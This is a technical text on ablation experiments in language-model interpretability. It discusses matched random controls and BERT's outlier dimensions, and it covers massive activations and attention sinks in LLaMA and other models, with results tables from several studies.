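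The existing code zeroed part of the attention block's output after the heads had been mixed, instead of zeroing the heads themselves. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those from zeroing the heads (r = 0.057), and the code selected five entirely different heads. A random control would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the slices selected by the faulty code also had large effects, which might well have exceeded those of random slices.

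Accuracy would have been a poor measure of damage because log probability can fall when accuracy does not. The model copied the right word 99.5% of the time, but its average log probability for that word was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. Ablating a head could lower that probability substantially and still leave the correct word ranked first. On a second task, simple addition, accuracy was already 0%, so it could not fall.

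Huang also ran the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the original model. The effects in the table are average drops in log probability, in nats, on the held-out examples.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
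| p-value of that difference | 0.078 | 0.001 |

None of the 1,000 random sets matched the selected heads on copying, nor did any of the 1,000 layer-matched sets, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons. Each set's score is the average effect of ablating its heads one at a time. Huang did not ablate the five selected heads together, so the result does not cover interactions between them.

The effects were very uneven. An average of 0.029 nats for random heads implies that the effects of all 144 heads add up to about 4.2 nats, and the five selected heads account for roughly half of that. The ranking of heads was nearly identical on the two sets of examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the heads whose ablation did the most damage on the first set were almost certain to beat random heads on the second. The controls therefore show that some heads reliably matter much more than others on this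 task, and that their layers do not explain why.

The damage in GPT-2 small was not clearly specific to copying. Ablating the selected heads also lowered the log probability of correct sums by 0.273 nats, although addition doesn't require copying a repeated word. The difference between the damage to copying and the damage to addition was 0.139 nats, which was larger than for most random sets, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). Huang committed in advance to report the result of one more run with 500 examples per task, and the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). If Huang had measured damage by accuracy, the heads would have appeared to have no effect on addition. The difference was clear in DistilGPT2, so the same procedure supported a claim of specificity in that model but not in the closely related GPT-2 small.

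### Neurons for Python constructs

Wilam avoided circular selection by choosing neurons for their activations instead of their effects. The study used OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model, and Python constructs such as the `for` loop. For each construct, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly, relative to their usual variation, when a word such as `for` played its grammatical role rather than appearing in, say, a comment. Wilam then zeroed these 7,373 neurons and measured the loss where the grammar determines the next token, which was possible for 16 constructs.

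| Training tokens seen by the model | Median ablation gap (nats) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The gap grew during training, which suggests that the selected neurons took on more of their function. It also varied widely between constructs. At the end of training, ablating the neurons for `try` did 5.95 nats more damage than ablating random neurons.

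The last two columns differ because a few random sets hit neurons that the model relied on heavily, which gave the damage from random sets a long tail. The spread of the random results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it made little sense to express the gap in standard deviations. Wilam's main claim is therefore about the constructs as a group. If removing the selected neurons did no more damage than removing random ones, the damage would rarely exceed the random average for 14 or more of the 16 constructs (p = 0.002). For eight of the constructs, however, at least one random set did as much damage as the selected neurons.

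The study had barely enough random sets to test constructs individually. Wilam used Holm's correction for multiple tests, which requires the smallest of 16 p-values to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, or 0.003115. With only 300 sets, no construct could have passed, however much damage ablating its neurons did.

Wilam also tried a cruder way of selecting neurons. The main method compares each neuron's response with its usual activity at similar positions in the code, which excludes neurons whose responses are large only because of where they are read. The cruder method ignores position, so it includes them. Its median gap at the end of training was 0.73 nats, compared with 0.40 for the main method. Wilam had expected this, because "ablation rewards size". A researcher who chose the method with the larger ablation gap would have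 chosen the one that selects neurons less closely tied to the construct.

### What each kind of match rules out

A matched control tests a specific alternative explanation by giving the random sets the property that might explain the damage.

| Random sets match the targeted set in | Explanation this rules out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing any set of this size does as much damage | The targeted components are unusual in some other respect |
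| Layer and component type | The targeted components are in fragile layers or of a fragile type | Components of the same type in the same layer differ greatly |
| Activation frequency | The targeted components are active on more tokens | They are larger when active |
| Magnitude | The targeted components are individually larger | Their contributions add up to a larger change |
| Norm of the change | The ablation changes the residual stream more | The change has an unusually harmful direction, for whatever reason |

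A random control for a circuit should also match the circuit's capacity, because an attention head and an MLP block each count as one component but have very different numbers of parameters.

Matching by layer works poorly when importance is uneven within the layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares selected attention heads in several models with ten random sets from the same layers. In one case, the selected heads in Pythia were mostly in the first layer, and removing them lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points. Removing the random sets lowered it by 21 points on average, but the effect of individual sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73. Removing at least one random set lowered accuracy more than removing the selected heads did, so the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18. The paper concludes that random heads from the same layer are not a precise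 control when the selected heads are concentrated in the first layer.

McKenzie and colleagues compared their 26 selected features with random features that were active about as often and as strongly. Removing the random features raised the recovery rate slightly, from 3.8% to 4.2%, while removing the selected features lowered it to 2.8%. General disruption from removing active features therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the drop, although they drew only three random sets, which cannot give a permutation p-value below 0.25. The function of the selected features also remains unclear. About half of them were more active when the model was off topic, as one would expect of features that detect a digression, but removing only the other half reduced recovery by a similar amount.

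The tokens where the effect is measured need to match too. Researchers usually remove a feature at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six sparse autoencoders on one model from the same starting point, so that their features corresponded. That token was the same in any two of them for only 13.9% of features. Most of the apparent difference in a feature's importance between autoencoders disappeared when Noël measured the effect at the same tokens in all of them. Dividing the effect by the size of the change could also reverse a comparison on identical data.

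### Features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested whether magnitude explains the effect of removing features that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each feature and measured the change in the word's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The controls were other features from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. Removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls in 178 of 208 tests, one per layer across seven model-autoencoder pairs.

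When the features in Gemma-2-2B were divided into quarters by activation size, the effect held in every quarter. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the single-word features always did more damage, the difference was 0.27 to 0.43 in the quarter with the smallest activations and 0.69 to 0.83 in the quarter with the largest. Activation size therefore increases the effect but does not account for it.

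These controls were also easy to beat because they had no connection with the word whose logit was measured, and removing them hardly changed that logit. By contrast, the researchers had selected each single-word feature because it aligned distinctly better with one word's vector in the model than with any other word's. Subtracting a feature that points partly along a word's vector might lower that word's logit for purely geometric reasons.

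Cho and colleagues therefore looked for controls with the same alignment to the word's vector, but found few. A typical single-word feature in Gemma-2-2B had at most two close matches among 16,000 features, and in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they analysed, it had none. Where close matches existed, removing them had almost no effect. When they used the nearest available features instead, removing the single-word features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine tests. But in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the nearest controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features. Those controls were also poorly matched, so alignment might explain even more of the effect there. A strict match can be impossible when the property to be matched nearly defines the targeted components.

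### Matching the size of the whole change

Sets of components with similar magnitudes can still add up to changes of different sizes, because the components may reinforce or cancel one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, addressed this in a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They identified the sparse autoencoder features active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

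The norm-matched control was made by adding up features active only in the direct run, in random order, until the combined vector was about as long as the one removed with the shared features. On a set of easy science questions, removing the shared features from Qwen3-8B lowered the answer's probability by 0.94 on average, compared with 0.14 for the control. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, with falls of 0.36 and 0.17.

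Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the shared features and not from how much they removed. But removing an equal number of features chosen only for their large activations also lowered the probability by 0.94 in Qwen3-8B, and by 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. The shared features may mostly be the ones with the largest activations, in which case we can't tell from this experiment whether being shared matters.

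Few features were also available for the controls. For Llama-3.1-8B on a test of logical reasoning, the shared features made up about 61% of the features active in either run. The remaining 39% were too few to form a random set with the same number of features, and if they were also smaller, their combined vector might often have been too short.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, avoided the shortage of controls by reusing the change that the ablation makes. Mean ablation of a block adds a vector to the residual stream. Their control adds the same vector with its entries shuffled, so (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). The shuffled vector has the same norm and is added at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

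They applied this test to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another way of passing information between parts of an image. In the smallest model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change did almost the same damage. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the 0.10-point margin they had set for equivalence. Much of the damage in this model therefore seems to depend on where a change enters and how large it is. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, so the test can detect an effect of content.

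Equal damage does not prove that the blocks' content is irrelevant. Shuffling can put large values in entries that are normally small, which could harm the model in a different way and happen to reduce accuracy by the same amount. As a check, Kousar and Zia reversed the signs of randomly chosen entries, which preserves each entry's size, and got similar results. The difference in MambaVision is also small partly because removing any one block did little damage. When they removed all the blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual effects, and far greater than the damage from the corresponding shuffled changes.

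## What did removing BERT's outlier dimensions show?

BERT is a transformer from 2018, trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 768 dimensions in its hidden state and about 110 million parameters. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that zeroing 48 of those parameters raised the model's loss by 2.23 nats, while zeroing 48 random parameters of the same kind raised it by about 0.01. The result attracted attention because earlier pruning studies had found such models very robust. The 48 parameters belong to two outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the hidden state with unusually large values or parameters across many layers and tokens.

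### Finding and removing the two dimensions

Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then adjusts each entry with two learned parameters:

$$y_i = \gamma_i \hat{x}_i + \beta_i$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the normalised entry, $\gamma_i$ is its scaling factor and $\beta_i$ is its bias. Kovaleva and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, only dimensions 308 and 381 qualified.

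This rule selects unusual parameters, which are not always large. Dimension 381 has one of the ten smallest scaling factors in every layer, but often a very large bias. In layer 11, its scaling factor is 0.185, compared with an average of 0.817, and its bias is 1.234, the largest in the layer. The bias is the same for every token, so part of the dimension's output cannot depend on the text.

To remove a dimension, Kovaleva and colleagues set its scaling factor and bias to zero in all 12 layers. The coordinate is then zero in every layer's output, whatever the input, so this is a form of zero ablation. For the control, they removed random sets of other dimensions in the same way and averaged the loss over 1,000 draws. They did this for six models, including these four:

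| Model | Intact loss (nats) | Random dimensions removed | Outlier dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Removing the outlier dimensions raises BERT-base's perplexity from about 10 to 93. The random control used 1,000 draws per model and did almost no damage on average, which is about as favourable as such a control can be. However, the randomly chosen dimensions were not matched to the outliers in size, and the random sets excluded the outlier dimensions by design.

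### How much of the gap does size explain?

Kovaleva and colleagues also tried two selection rules based on size alone. They ranked the scaling factors across all layers and zeroed the largest ones along with their biases. They then did the same starting from the largest biases. The table gives the loss of BERT-base for each choice.

| Parameters chosen | 24 removed | 48 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.31 | 2.32 |
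| Largest scaling factors | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Largest biases | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Outlier dimensions | 3.32 (308) or 2.44 (381) | 4.53 (both) |

With 48 parameters removed, the loss is 2.21 nats higher after removing outliers than after removing random parameters. The gap is 1.10 nats for the largest biases and 0.42 for the largest scaling factors. Kovaleva and colleagues describe the loss after magnitude-based removal as 1.3 times smaller than after outlier removal, but that ratio includes the intact model's loss of 2.30 nats. Removing the outliers increases the loss twice as much as removing the largest biases does.

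When 24 parameters are removed, size explains even more of the gap. Removing the largest biases produces a gap 89% as large as removing dimension 308 does, and it does more than six times as much damage as removing dimension 381. The part of the gap that size doesn't explain appears mainly when both dimensions are removed together. Removing them separately does 1.02 and 0.14 nats of damage, a total of 1.16, but removing them together does 2.23. Normalisation could produce an interaction like this, as in the earlier example with two large entries.

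The largest-bias set is not an independent control, though, because the 24 largest biases in the model almost certainly include several from the outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues list the parameters of both outlier dimensions in each layer, and dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in 8 of the 12 layers. The outlier dimensions cannot account for all 24, since dimension 381 has an unremarkable bias in some layers, such as −0.021 in the last.

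Because of this overlap, much of the damage from removing the largest biases may come from the outlier parameters among them, and large biases elsewhere could be fairly harmless. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that half of the gap is due to size in general. Still, a researcher who knew nothing about these dimensions and removed the largest biases would have found a gap of 1.10 nats over random parameters. A gap of that size is therefore no evidence for any particular hypothesis about what the parameters do. A cleaner control would remove the largest biases outside dimensions 308 and 381.

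The outlier set also differs from the largest-bias set in that it covers the same two coordinates in every layer. BERT adds each block's input to its output before normalising, so if only one layer zeroes a coordinate, later layers can write to it again. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing the outliers from only the first layer or only the last did little harm, and that the harm grew as they included more layers. They attribute the effect to both the size of the parameters and their consistent position.

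### Removal before and after fine-tuning

GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Researchers fine-tune BERT for each task by adding a small classifier on top and training the model further on examples. Kovaleva and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions either before or after fine-tuning. The table gives changes in points on each task's own scale, which is accuracy for most tasks and a correlation for the first two.

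| Task | Intact score | Random pair removed after | Outliers removed after | Outliers removed before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 88.8 | 0.0 | −44.1 | −1.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.8 | −0.5 | −32.3 | −2.9 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 84.1 | +0.3 | −27.9 | −1.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.5 | +0.1 | −20.8 | −1.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 89.8 | +0.1 | −13.0 | −0.7 |
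| Matching answers to questions (QNLI) | 90.6 | 0.0 | −12.2 | −2.3 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 61.7 | +0.5 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 87.2 | −1.1 | −8.6 | −1.1 |

Removing BERT's outlier dimensions after fine-tuning hurt performance on every task. A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that a task depends less on those dimensions, because a score of 61.7 on a two-way choice can fall only about 12 points before it reaches the level of guessing.

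Removing the two dimensions before fine-tuning lowered performance by about 1.5 points on average across the tasks, although the paper's text gives 1.1. Four passes through the task data adjusted the rest of the network enough for BERT to do without them. The model fine-tuned with the dimensions in place therefore needs them only because its other weights developed around them, and a nearly identical network can perform the task without them. Qwen-2.5-72B showed the same pattern when a brief adjustment repaired heavy damage from magnitude pruning.

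The recovery is weaker evidence about what the dimensions contained. Kovaleva and colleagues expected it, because even a BERT with random weights and no pre-training can learn GLUE tasks fairly well. Fine-tuning could have worked by replacing lost information or by correcting a disruption. The experiment shows that if the two dimensions hold anything these tasks require, BERT can readily learn to supply it in another way.

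The two dimensions also affected tasks differently. Removing 308 alone lowered scores by 23.4 points on sentence similarity and 2.2 on grammatical acceptability, while removing 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. Later work found that the two dimensions matter most at different depths of the network, so this double dissociation may simply reflect which layers' disruption hurts each task most, rather than 308 handling meaning and 381 handling grammar.

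### Token frequency and attention

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) first repeated the GLUE experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Removing both outliers lowered average MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 84.5%. On some tasks, the damage varied greatly between runs. The sentence-similarity score without the outliers averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 15.3, so the exact drop in any single run, including the original 44 points, is not very informative.

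Puccetti and colleagues also tightened the definition of an outlier dimension, because removing some dimensions with unusual parameters did little harm. Under the new definition, an outlier must have unusual parameters, and removing it must reduce accuracy on MNLI by at least five times the usual amount. For BERT-base, this selects the same two dimensions. But the definition guarantees a large gap on MNLI, so studies that adopt it cannot use that gap as evidence that outliers matter.

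Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT on Wikipedia text and found that a token's value in the outlier dimensions correlated with how common the token is in text like BERT's training data. The correlation reached about 0.5, far higher than for random dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had similarly found that, in several models, the dimensions that dominated comparisons between tokens were particularly sensitive to the full stop and to the first position in the text.

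The correlation with token frequency explains the damage from removing dimension 381 better than the damage from removing 308. For 381, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, and removing the dimension from layers 4 to 6 also does the most damage. For 308, the correlation is high in the early layers, but removal does the most damage near the end. If removing 308 did damage because the model lost information about token frequency, we would expect the correlation and the damage to peak in the same layers.

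Removing the outliers also changed BERT's attention patterns. In the intact model, many heads attend to the same few tokens from every position, often punctuation marks or the special markers that BERT places at the start and end of a text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, links this pattern to heads with no useful information to add, which can direct their attention to a marker whose contribution is close to zero. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers, the pattern vanished from the tenth layer's attention maps in the one example they show. Over 1,500 passages, they measured only a correlation, in which tokens with large values in the outlier dimensions tended to receive more attention.

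BERT's weights fit this account. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions with unusually large attention weights. Dimension 381 stood out in seven layers of the query weights and eight layers of the key weights, which together determine what each head attends to. Dimension 308 stood out in eight layers of the output weights, through which heads write to the hidden state. They did not ablate these weights in BERT, so their result shows only that the attention heads could readily use the two dimensions.

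Finally, across 200,000 sentences, the model without outlier dimensions filled in common words more often and rare words less often than the intact model. This would make sense if the model could no longer use the context well, since common words are then more likely to be correct.

If removing two dimensions breaks a pattern that attention heads use on every text, the 44-point drop on GLUE's sentence similarity task shows only that comparing sentences requires a working model, not that the dimensions take part in the comparison. The broken pattern would also explain why scores fell on every task and why BERT recovered so well with retraining. Puccetti and colleagues propose the link between lost attention and lower scores as a hypothesis, which one could test by restoring the original attention patterns in the ablated model and measuring how much performance returns.

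They tested whether token frequency causes the outliers by training three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator marker after every sentence. The second model's text had one only every 256 tokens, which made the marker about ten times rarer. In the third model's text, random rare words replaced many common ones.

| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI, intact | After removing the most damaging dimension |
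|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Separator once per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Common words often replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Replacing common words almost eliminated the damage, as the frequency account predicts. But that model was also worse to begin with, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the change. The second model fits the account less well, because making the separator much rarer more than doubled the damage. The researchers suggest that this model depended more on its outlier dimension because it had developed only one.

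### Predicting the answer from one dimension

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) take a quite different view in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way GLUE tasks and found the dimension of the final representation that varied most between sentences. They then classified each sentence using only that dimension, according to whether its value was above or below a cutoff chosen on training data.

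In GPT-2, using a single outlier dimension worked almost as well as using all 768. Accuracy on film reviews was 91.7% with one dimension and 91.8% with all of them, and the averages over the five tasks were 79.7% and 81.9%. If one outlier dimension holds the answer, removing it might harm the task because the answer is lost rather than because the model is generally disrupted.

For BERT, the same test gives much less support to this view. The dimension with the most variance averaged 69.4%, against 83.6% for the full model, and RoBERTa showed a similar shortfall. Other dimensions in BERT did far better. In matching answers to questions, the dimension with the fifth-largest variance reached 89.7%, close to the full model's 90.1%. But if several dimensions each contain the answer, removing one should do little harm, so the content of any one dimension does not explain a large drop well.

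The papers also define outlier dimensions differently. Rudman and colleagues call a dimension an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average, while Kovaleva and colleagues used normalisation parameters. The variance definition would miss a dimension that equals 50 on every input, even though setting it to zero could do enormous damage. By that definition, BERT had 2 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 62 across the tasks and runs afterward.

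Fine-tuning itself should produce variance of this kind. Suppose a dimension's values centre on $-d$ for negative reviews and $+d$ for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre and equally many reviews of both kinds. Its variance is $1 + d^2$. With $d = 0.2$, the variance is 1.04 and a cutoff at zero classifies 58% of reviews correctly. With $d = 3$, the variance is 10 and the cutoff is right 99.9% of the time. Training a model to separate two classes therefore tends to give the most informative dimensions the most variance. This would explain the strong correlation Rudman and colleagues found between a dimension's variance and its accuracy. It explains the GPT-2 result less completely, because the three dimensions with the most variance there were already outliers before fine-tuning.

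Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value in a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. Their experiment shows that the answer can be decoded from that value, which is the second rung of Huang's ladder, but not that the classifier relies on it.

General disruption is the better-supported explanation for BERT's dimensions 308 and 381. Removing them harmed BERT's ability to fill in words before it had learned any GLUE task, and it learned the tasks well without them. The question is more open for GPT-2. Both explanations can also be true of one dimension, which might combine a large constant with smaller variation that reflects the answer. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation, which keeps the constant, would show how much each part contributes.

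### Outlier dimensions in newer models

More recent studies have found outlier dimensions in many GPT-type language models, which predict the next token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight such models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in the layer for at least half of the inputs. They then measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly with these dimensions zeroed. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions instead never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

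| Model | Outlier dimensions | Average size (standard deviations above the mean) | Accuracy, intact → without outliers | Different tokens predicted, intact → without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
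| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |

The size of a model's outliers poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses when they are removed. OPT and Gemma have the most extreme outliers of the eight models and lost the least accuracy, although they also have the fewest outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues found that in these two models the outliers contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they favour, possibly because the contributions cancel out.

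In five of the models, including Pythia and Qwen, the outliers promote common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia and zeroed the other 5,084, the model mostly predicted a few words such as "the" and "a". The push towards these words is nearly constant. Even when Pythia correctly predicts "States", the outliers favour "the", but the other dimensions outweigh them. Without its outliers, the model predicts common words less often, the opposite of what Puccetti and colleagues saw in BERT.

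This is much stronger evidence about function than the accuracy gap alone, because it traces how the dimensions affect each word's score. Dimensions that apparently do different things produced similar gaps in Qwen and StableLM. Qwen lost 17.7 points and StableLM lost 19.2, but Qwen then predicted a wider variety of tokens, while StableLM predicted a much narrower one.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the importance of outlier dimensions to normalisation. They found fixed dimensions with large values on most tokens in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, unlike massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens. They argue that these dimensions control the scale of the rest of the vector. In one of their models, dimension 304 dominated the hidden state, but the learned constant that multiplies it after normalisation was as low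 as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. The large value thus helps set the number by which the model divides every entry, and the small constant then shrinks the value itself to almost nothing.

They tested this by training two-billion-parameter models with a small learned gate after each normalisation step, which gave the models another way to control the scale. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the final loss fell from 1.957 to 1.951. When they instead capped activations at 10 and left out the gate, the loss rose to 1.960. The differences in loss are tiny, but the fall in activation size suggests that models develop large outliers partly because they lack a more direct way to rescale.

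The mechanism in BERT cannot be exactly the same. Dimension 381 also has very small scaling factors, but BERT then adds a bias that is often large, so the value remains in the hidden state after normalisation. The next layer's attention heads can use it, and it affects the next normalisation step.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) treats such dimensions as nearly constant. The paper predicts how a token's average representation changes from layer to layer in models including GPT-2, Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-3. Normalisation spreads a small error in one outlier dimension to all other dimensions, so the researchers tried fixing 10 to 53 outlier dimensions per model at their average values. This modestly improved the predictions for most models. Because the method predicts averages, it cannot rule out that small variations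 in these dimensions matter for individual texts.

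## Can a component be indispensable and carry no information about the input?

A value that is the same on every input carries no information about the text, yet a model may depend on it completely. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report an example in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a single value in the hidden state a massive activation if its size is above 100 and at least about a thousand times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 hidden-state values for a short sentence are massive.

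### Four values in LLaMA2-7B

The four values lie in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues changed only these values, at the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the computation as usual. They did the same in LLaMA2-13B, where the values appear in layer 4. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

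| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so zeroing four numbers left the model doing no better than guessing. Zeroing four median-sized values did no damage, so this ablation gap is about as large as it can be.

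The last row shows that the gap does not come from information the values carry about the text. Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. Zero ablation removes both the average $\mu$ and each text's deviation from it, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes for attention heads. Only the deviation depends on the input, and removing it left perplexity at 5.47. The damage from zeroing therefore comes from the loss of $\mu$, a constant that was present throughout training. It works like the bias $b$ in $y = wx + b$, which shifts every output but does not depend on $x$.

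Mean ablation in LLaMA2-7B still preserves the position of the first full stop or line break, which depends on the text. Two of the four values occur there, and the ablation put their averages back in the same positions. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, so their position does not depend on the text, and mean ablation was harmless there too.

Together, the zeroing and mean-ablation experiments support the claim that the model needs a large fixed value in these four places. Zeroing alone would also have seemed to confirm a hypothesis that the four values encode the topic of the text. Mean ablation refutes that hypothesis, because it erases any difference between topics without hurting the model's performance.

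### How the values affect attention

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The score for how much token $k$ attends to an earlier token $i$ is the dot product of $k$'s query and $i$'s key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights $p_{ki}$ that add up to 1, and the head's output at $k$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

When a vector contains massive entries, such as the 2,622 and 1,547 in the earlier example, normalisation before each attention block shrinks the ordinary entries almost to zero. The result is close to a fixed vector with two non-zero entries. Tokens with massive activations therefore have nearly the same key and value vectors, whatever the words are.

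In LLaMA2-7B, these keys tend to receive slightly positive scores, while most other scores are negative. If one of these keys scores 1 and 20 other keys score −4 each, softmax gives the first 88% of the attention. Researchers use the term *attention sink* for a token that attracts most of the attention regardless of its meaning.

Sun and colleagues split each head's output into the part from the set $C$ of tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens:

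$$\text{output}_k = \sum_{i \in C} p_{ki} v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_{ki} v_i$$

The first sum was nearly identical across tokens $k$ and across texts. The attention block therefore adds an almost constant vector to the residual stream, and the massive activations make this possible.

If models develop massive activations to obtain this constant, a model with the constant built in should not develop them. Sun and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models in which each head had an extra learned key and value vector, as if every text contained one more token with no content. The massive activations disappeared, most of the attention went to the extra key, and the models performed as well as a standard one. Three other designs failed to remove the massive activations. One added only a constant vector to the output, and another added an extra key and value vector fixed at zero, so neither a constant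 nor somewhere to put surplus attention was enough by itself.

Later experiments complicate this account. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) took the three dimensions with the largest massive activations in each of three models and set them, at every layer and token, to zero or to their median in that layer.

| Model | Loss in nats, before → after | Attention on the first token, before → after |
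|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 → 8.3 | 54.7% → 55.0% |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 → 9.2 | 64.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 → 14.1 | 67.5% → 4.9% |

Overwriting random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18 nats, so the ablation gap was very large in all three models. But the attention sink collapsed only in Llama-3-8B, so something else must explain the damage in the other two. Li used only eight texts, but the effects are too large for that to matter much.

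In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% and 44.7%), and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. When they replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, the largest activation was only 153, but sinks became more common.

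Attention sinks therefore don't require massive activations, even though a trained Llama model uses massive activations to produce them. As with BERT's outlier dimensions, the values are indispensable to a finished network, but a similar network can learn to work without them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), by contrast, argues that massive activations have a function, because small models given a separate, protected channel for their answers rebuilt the activations inside it. The two results are compatible if models need some fixed reference and standard normalisation makes a huge value an easy way to get one.

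### The same intervention in more models

The original interventions covered only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated them on 17 models with massive activations. They averaged the activations at first tokens separately from those at later tokens, because the two differ greatly in size. The table shows some of the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text that begins with the usual special start marker.

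| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
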